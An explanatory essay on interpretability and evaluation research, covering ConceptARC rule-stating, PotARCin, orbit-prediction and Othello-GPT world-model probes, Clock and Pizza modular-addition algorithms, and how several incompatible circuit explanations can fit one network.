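Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability that the test is meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried to measure both on ConceptARC by asking models for the rule as well as the grid. The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour. OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the test inputs. People, who saw coloured pictures, managed 73.0% on their first attempt. (The original study reported 83% to 97%, depending on the concept, because it allowed three attempts.)

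The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended (using the concept the task was built around), unintended (fitting all the examples but relying on something else) or incorrect (not fitting the examples). In one task, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples only because of which digits happen to stand for which colours. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest digits and took the second smallest of them, which gave the right grid.

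These are the rules that accompanied correct grids. "With Python" means that the model could write and run programs.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
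| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Nearly a third of o3's correct grids in the first row came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. That comparison is less certain because many people wrote something unclear or nothing useful, as the last column shows. If all those rules had been unintended or incorrect, people would have done about as badly as o3 with Python. That seems unlikely, and 91.1% of the people's rules that the researchers could classify were intended. But the size of the difference between people and models depends on what one assumes about the unclassified rules. The original study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

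A fairer comparison might also give people the digits, since they might then find the same numerical patterns. Nobody has tried this. Beger and colleagues reply that the result wouldn't affect their main point that a high score on the digits doesn't establish humanlike abstraction, although others had treated it as if it did.

They also tested for the numerical shortcut directly by replacing each digit in the original ARC tasks with an arbitrary symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and giving the tasks to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The concept doesn't depend on the symbols, so the model must have been relying on the digits in some way. The experiment doesn't show whether it used their order, as Gemini did, or simply had more practice with grids written in digits.

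### When the score understates what a model has learned

When the models received pictures instead of digits, their grid accuracy fell sharply, but the accuracy of their stated rules fell less. The table compares how often each model, with access to Python, produced the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The rule figures for digits are calculated from the published shares.

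| Model | Digits: right grid | Digits: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were shown as pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misread the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place, or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A tester who looked only at the grids would conclude that Gemini had almost none of the concepts, even though it could describe nearly a quarter of the rules.

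The grids o3 drew scored 20 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Claude more often had the right rule and then drew the wrong grid, while o3 more often reached the right grid in another way. A designer who wants a model that has the concepts therefore has no reason to prefer o3 for its higher grid score.

### Does a stated rule show how the model got its answer?

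This reading of the results depends on the models having used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even when the grid was wrong, and found that it did in 92% to 98% of cases. This rules out the possibility that the models wrote plausible rules unrelated to their answers. But a model could reach the grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits it, so the check doesn't prove that the models used their stated rules.

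The rule a model states can also change between runs. The researchers ran 48 of the test inputs three times, and each model stated a rule of the same class all three times for only about 55% of them. The overall share of each class hardly changed, so these shares describe the model reasonably well, but a single rule from one run describes only that attempt.

A tester can also check whether a model can use a rule it has stated. In the study that introduced keystone sets, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then judged whether examples fit the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit examples of these concepts. GPT-4o, for instance,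 correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought this method to ARC. For each of 400 tasks, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a pair that breaks it
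- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The five models tested produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of tasks in the usual test, but passed all five new tests for only 21% to 58%. Much of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since even a model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass five independent ones only 59% of the time. The change in the models' order is more informative. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the usual test, with 63.4% against 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five new tests for 38.6% of tasks, against 20.6% for MiniMax.

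Because a computer can run the programs, they can be used to check whether the model follows the rules it states. Sometimes the model's program handled all of a task's own examples correctly, but the model made a mistake in one of the other tests. If the model had applied the rule in its program, the program should give the same wrong answer. It did so in only 21.1% of these cases. In the rest, the model's answer contradicted a rule it had written down correctly. But the model did each test in a separate conversation and had to infer the rule from the examples again each time, so it may have inferred a different rule rather than failed to follow the one it had written.

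The study also compared two ways to use the same number of tests. On 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed in all five ways, testing five different uses once each exposed a failure somewhat more often (25.5% of the time) than testing one use five times (20.2%). Given ten fresh sets of tests for each of these tasks, GPT-5.4 failed at least one set on 15 of the 20. The study had chosen tasks that the model had already passed once, so some of those first passes were probably luck.

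None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best current models may fail at quite different rates. The definitions came from models of the GPT-4o generation, and the ConceptARC rules came from o3 and competing models from 2025. PotARCin tested Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with little reasoning. The ConceptARC-100 results cover only open-weight models.

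### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

All the tests so far use the concept in the form the network encountered. A stricter test is whether the concept helps the network learn something new. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets very well because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws predict the same positions, but we can also use them to calculate things we can't work out from ellipses alone, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

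Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned the law of force that Newton used to explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their past ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

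They then trained the same network a little further to output the force on a planet, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. When the network learned the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, its predictions for the other positions were poor. The researchers repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of the data and got five different formulas. One of them was

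F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

in which the distance to the sun plays no part. Another added the distance to 8,569.2 and took the sine. None came close to Newton's law.

A simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases recovered Newton's law from all five samples when it had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the data did not cause the network's poor predictions. Those predictions are therefore good evidence that the network's earlier training had not prepared it to learn about forces. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network applies a separate law to each sample. A program that looks for a short formula to fit bad predictions may well find a different one each time, even if the network computes the same inaccurate function throughout.

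### The inductive-bias probe

A network could fail to learn about forces for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe, which measures how a network generalises from small amounts of new data. Despite its name, it doesn't read the network's internal activity. In one of their simpler settings, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and the network has learned to predict the next move (left, right or stay) from the moves so far.

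1. Choose a world model and use it to sort the inputs into states. Here the state is the walker's position. From position 1, both "right" and "right, right, left" end at position 2, so they share a state.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences of moves accordingly.
3. Train a copy of the network further on these 100 sequences, and record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
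4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random labels until there are 100 trained copies.
5. For pairs of sequences in the same state, count how often a copy gives both the same label. For pairs in different states, count how often the labels differ across the copies.

If the network learns in terms of positions, it will treat "right" and "right, right, left" alike whatever labels the states received, because both sequences end in the same position. The second count is necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first. The probe measures only whether the network generalises in line with the world model. It doesn't measure accuracy, because several labellings may fit the 100 examples and the world model gives no basis for choosing between them.

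The researchers also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. Before they applied the probe, every network they had trained on the two settings almost always predicted a legal move. Some of the scores are below, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the predictions carry no information about the state. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
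|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The LSTM did well on the line, as one might expect from a network that carries a state forward from move to move. In Othello, the transformer trained on 20 million games was worse at telling boards apart than one that started from random weights, because it tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. It scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The researchers also took networks trained to predict moves and trained them to draw the board. The drawings often contained errors but still allowed the right moves, because the networks had kept the distinctions that matter for predicting moves.

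For the planets, the state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers used random linear functions of it as labels. They compared the network's predictions with those of a simple model given the state directly. If the network had learned Newton's description, it would have treated two moments as similar whenever the simple model did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

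The first training can be useful even if the network scores low. On a new task, predicting which player has more pieces on the board, the Othello transformer trained on games reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one with random weights. The scores also depend on the number of examples in step 2. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's score for telling boards apart rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for treating the same board alike fell from 0.70 to 0.58. The probe is therefore suited to comparing networks under the same conditions, and no particular score should count as a pass mark.

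In a small experiment, Vafa's team gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the size of the force at ten points, without explaining that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were also poor, although Newton's law surely appears many times in their training data. The result shows that the models didn't recognise where the law applied, but they might still be able to apply it if someone asked for a force.

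### From Kepler to Newton by changing the learner

Despite the orbit result, predicting positions may still be a suitable task for teaching a network about forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) kept a simplified form of the task and changed the learner in three ways.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the binned positions with ordinary continuous numbers. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random codes, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, and that its codes turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances poorly will have difficulty calculating a force that depends on them.

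With continuous numbers, small errors built up as the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, and in some runs the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add a little random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with errors in them. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best networks that used bins.

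The network still hadn't learned the Newtonian method. Probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). The network had 100 past positions, plenty to fit an ellipse and follow it. The third change limited it to the last two positions. Probes could then read the force almost perfectly (0.999), and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

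Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the next position is approximately

next = 2 · current − previous + (Δt)² · a

where Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is 1/r² towards the sun, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without any force it would carry on in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it by 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is where it really goes. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict this without working out something equivalent to the force.

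These results are hard to attribute to the task alone. Predicting positions allowed both solutions, and the length of the network's memory determined which one it learned. But the task still favoured Kepler's solution, because the networks with long memories predicted more accurately. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise, while Newton's method uses only two points. A designer who picked the network with the lowest error would have picked Kepler's solution every time. To get Newton's, the designer had to accept a higher error and already know that the force depends only on the present state.

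The fix would probably need adjusting for the original data. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet and a sun of constant mass, but the sun's mass varied in the simulations by Vafa's team. The same two positions then lead to different next positions depending on the sun's mass, and the network would need at least a third position to infer that mass.

The two studies also used different tests. Vafa and colleagues measured whether a network could use what it had learned to predict forces from a few examples, while Liu and colleagues checked whether a probe could find the force inside the network. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive-bias probe, so it is still unknown whether the network with the short memory would learn about forces any faster than the one that fitted ellipses.

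## Looking inside the network for the intended solution

A probe could read the force of gravity almost perfectly from the network that saw only two past positions, but that doesn't prove that the network predicts orbits by calculating the force. A network can encode information without using it. Gerigk and colleagues' robot models, for example, still encoded the cue from the scene after scrubbing, although they had largely stopped acting on it. Researchers therefore need interventions as well as probes to test which information a network uses.

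### What a probe shows

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and, for each one, records the activity x of one layer and the true value of the quantity of interest. A linear probe scores each possible value with a weighted sum of the numbers in x and picks the value with the highest score. A non-linear probe is a small network with a hidden layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

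A non-linear probe's extra power is a problem because the probe may solve the task itself. A large enough probe could learn to calculate the parity of a short string from the raw bits, and its success would show nothing about the network that passed them on. Researchers therefore need two baselines. One is the best score possible without any network, such as the score from always giving the most common answer. The other is the score of the same kind of probe on an untrained network of the same design, whose random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information. The probe's accuracy is evidence that the network learned something only if it exceeds both baselines.

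### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and had to predict the next one. Othello-GPT was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its accuracy.

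Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated this with different labels, "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. These are the accuracies in the best layer:

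| Probe | Labels | Study | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | Li and colleagues | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | Li and colleagues | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | Nanda and colleagues | 37% | 99.6% |

A probe can reach 74% accuracy on a network with random weights without any information about colours. About 53% of the squares are empty, and the list of moves shows directly which ones. A probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colours of the other 47% would be right about 76% of the time. The non-linear probe's 98.3% is therefore good evidence that the network learned to keep track of colours during training.

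The 37% in the last row is a much weaker baseline. It is lower than the score for answering "empty" every time, and Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% without any network by naming the most common state of each square at that point in the game. The 99.6% is still far above all of these figures.

The labels mattered so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when s · t = 1. A network that stores s and t has enough information to determine the colour, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no weighted sum gives their product. A non-linear probe can calculate the product, and a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" needs only s. Nanda and colleagues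 also found attention heads that attended only to every second move, that is, to the moves of one player. This representation makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

The later result shows that a probe may fail only because the researcher was looking for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues had reasonably concluded from their linear probes that the network had no simple linear representation of the board.

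### Changing the board and watching the moves

If Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves, changing the board in its activity should change the moves it predicts. Li and colleagues did this by adjusting the activity in small steps until their non-linear probe reported that one disc had changed colour. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer could restore the original disc from parts of the activity that they hadn't touched, so they edited every layer from the fourth onwards. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit,

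x′ = x + αv

where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength of the push.

Both teams compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it predicted:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
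| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, add a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, add a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The results for unreachable boards are especially strong evidence that the network calculates moves from the discs, because it can't have stored answers for boards that never occur. Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In nearly every case, these were the squares that made the move legal.

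Later work looked at how the network uses the board to predict moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The answers explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the fifth layer. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal.

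To test this, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 7.9% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly help predict the moves they seem to be for, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions with the pattern, so the network must have other ways to find it.

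A person would state one rule that covers every line on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to have many local rules. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of one neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. As stated, this rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it will sometimes be wrong unless other neurons correct it. Some of this duplication may come from the network's design, because each square is a separate symbol and nothing in the architecture lets the network reuse a rule for one row in the next.

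Other language models also learn the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all 20 million games, every model made fewer than 0.1% errors on the next move. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. A model that updated a complete board after its own move should predict the second move about as accurately as the first. The models' internal activity was also very similar after being aligned with a linear map. Yuan and Søgaard take this as stronger evidence for a shared board than probes can give. But they compared the last hidden layers, which feed directly into the predictions, so the activity there may well be similar just because the models predict the same moves.

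### Does predicting legal moves require a board?

Finding the legal moves in Othello doesn't logically require knowing the board. A table of every possible game with its legal next moves would be enough, although no network could store it. Near the end of a game, a network can also find the legal moves without knowing the whole board, because a disc's colour matters only if a straight line from an empty square can reach it. If only the corner square A1 is empty, the colours of at most 21 of the 63 discs matter.

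Othello-GPT seems to take advantage of this. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network had found all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes found the moves before the probes could read the full board, and this became more common as the board filled up. But editing the network's representation of the board changed the predictions even in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs several circuits in parallel, including simpler ones that can handle late positions without the full board.

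Representing the board is a convenient way to predict moves because the colour of one disc can affect many moves in many different games. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) makes a similar point in general terms. According to its theory, whether a network learns a world model depends on a bias towards low complexity, the tasks it trains on and its architecture, so the task alone doesn't determine what the network learns.

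A world model can also be a trivial finding, as it would be if Othello-GPT had been trained to print the board after every move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires the network's computation to pass through the world model, and adds conditions to check that the model doesn't follow trivially from the data or the task. Othello-GPT does fairly well by this standard. Its outputs reveal only part of the board, and tests on the untrained network show that the inputs don't supply the colours in a form that a probe can easily read.

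The probe results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, whose Othello transformer often confused different boards that allow the same moves. The two results come from different networks, but both could hold even for the same one. Vafa's team gave each copy of their network 100 labelled examples, whereas the linear probes took about 100,000 to converge. A network can represent the whole board without using it to generalise from a few examples of a new task.

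### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers compared the Othello network with one proposed world model, but addition modulo a fixed number is a small enough task that they can compare rival algorithms in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that they used two different methods. They call one the Clock, which is the trigonometric method from the grokking experiments. They call the other the Pizza, which nobody had described before.

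Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. Here they are for 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12, with the numbers 30° apart:

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers | 8 at 240°, 6 at 180° | 8 at 240°, 6 at 180° |
| Combine them | add the angles: 420°, which is 60° | average the two points: a point at 210° |
| Read the answer | 60° is the position of 2 | double the angle: 420°, which is 60°, the position of 2 |

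The Pizza works because pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre. For example, the average of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and the average of 0 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 30°. Doubling either angle gives 60°. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the Pizza its name.

To add two angles, the Clock has to multiply their coordinates:

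cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

Attention can do this because it multiplies two quantities calculated from the input. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. ReLU units easily produce absolute values, which are enough to double an angle approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a trained network does the doubling more accurately. Each of its neurons adds the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates an integral that gives the doubled angle.

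If there are p numbers and w = 2πk/p, where k sets how many places apart on the circle neighbouring numbers are, the logits for a possible answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the averaged point from the centre. It depends on how far apart the inputs are, as three sums that all equal 2 modulo 12 show:

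| Sum | Clock: logit for 2 | Clock: logit for 3 | Pizza: logit for 2 | Pizza: logit for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle whatever their sum is, and the Pizza method can't determine the answer. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that different pairs are nearly opposite on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

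### Which network learns which method

A trained network gives the same answers whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza method, so Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logit for the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. They divided this by how much the logit varies over all pairs. The ratio should be low for the Pizza method, where the logit depends largely on that difference. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

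They also calculated how each logit would change if a or b moved slightly from its place on the circle. The Pizza uses only the average of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. On a scale where 1 means the effects are identical, the Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33.

The Clock network was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the Pizza network was the same except that its attention was constant, so it had no way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a larger share, perhaps because extra width helps the ReLU units more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

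But most of the networks didn't place their numbers on clean circles. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks did, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods these networks used for later work.

The measurements can also mislead. Yip and colleagues examined networks with constant attention whose logits looked more like the Clock's. These networks used the Pizza, but they also added weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which handled the sums where the Pizza fails. Someone looking only at the logits could have classified them as Clocks.

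### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, even though each remainder alone allows several answers.

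According to this account, the neurons do something similar. Each neuron responds in a regular wave around the circle, so it favours some possible answers over others. Neurons with different frequencies favour different sets of answers, and only the right answer is in every set. With a prime modulus such as 59, these sets don't correspond to exact remainders, so McCracken and colleagues call the method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

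This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If the logits are sums of simple waves with m random frequencies, then

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

is enough for the right answer to beat every other by more than a fraction δ of its own logit, with probability at least ρ. Here n is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and eight for n = 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They could also replace the neurons in the first layer with simple waves, and most networks kept their accuracy. Later layers of the deeper transformers needed a second kind of wave.

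The two papers hardly disagree about what the networks do, but they describe it at different levels, much as two programs can both carry out a breadth-first search while storing the list differently. Networks with different architectures have all found the same solution in the sense that they exploit the circular structure of the problem instead of storing the sums. At a more detailed level, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, because when someone removes a circle, only the Pizza fails on opposite numbers.

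The level of description therefore has to suit the question, and an abstract description is useful only if it rules something out. "It adds modulo 59" is also true of a look-up table. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem rules out the table, because we would have no reason to expect a table to use a few frequencies whose number grows so slowly with the modulus.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

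The Clock and the Pizza are both tidy methods, but a network can also give perfect output with a poorly organised one. Kumar and colleagues showed this with two networks for drawing a skull. One came from Picbreeder. They gave the other the same layout, with random starting weights, and trained it until the pictures matched. Left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer of the Picbreeder network and persisted to the output, whereas nothing in the trained network was symmetric until the final layer.

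Changing some single weights in the Picbreeder network had recognisable effects, such as opening and closing the mouth or making the skull wink. In the trained network, changing almost any weight broke the skull's symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's split and tangled organisation a fractured entangled representation.

The trained network might still be well organised in terms of combinations of units. Othello-GPT's representation of the board similarly looked disorganised until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined other combinations of units, and also changed all the weights at once in random directions. The trained network still produced distorted skulls, while the Picbreeder network produced sensible variations.

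The order of learning may explain the difference. Picbreeder's users bred pictures they liked, and the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a face. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave the same evolutionary algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, and it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that optimizing directly for a target causes some of the harm, whatever the training method.

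It is much less clear how far this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 got both right. The larger model may have had one procedure for adding objects of any kind, or separate procedures for more kinds of object, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to replace the words at given positions in a sentence. This is weak evidence too, since the replacement words also had to fit the grammar around them.

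The best evidence Kumar and colleagues cite is an analysis of a Claude model, which found that the model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. This fits their hypothesis, but the analysis didn't include the test that distinguished the two skull networks, which is to change the weights and see whether related abilities change together. We also don't know whether a network that learned to draw thousands of skulls would discover symmetry, which they suggest testing.

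### When several explanations fit one network

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network, even when researchers test them with interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to calculate XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network can calculate this as "either bit, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". This network was small enough to search exhaustively for signs of each method.

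They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates that fit their activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. A match was perfect if changing the algorithm's intermediate values always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

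As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by the circuit search grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, which fits the argument that extra tasks leave fewer solutions.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be different in large ones, where nobody can count all the explanations. But they also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally small, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

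Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about a common kind of intervention. Suppose a researcher thinks that part of the network's activity holds an intermediate variable of an algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces that part of its activity with the same part from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

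To find the part of a network's activity that represents the variable, researchers usually train a map that rearranges the activity to separate the variable from everything else. If this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that produces it, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps.

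The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A random network still carries the names forward, and the map can learn the rest of the computation, so in effect the researchers found a solution that they had trained into the map themselves.

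### Narrowing the explanations

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. It may therefore miss a variable that the network uses, though allowing any map can turn up variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Earlier researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

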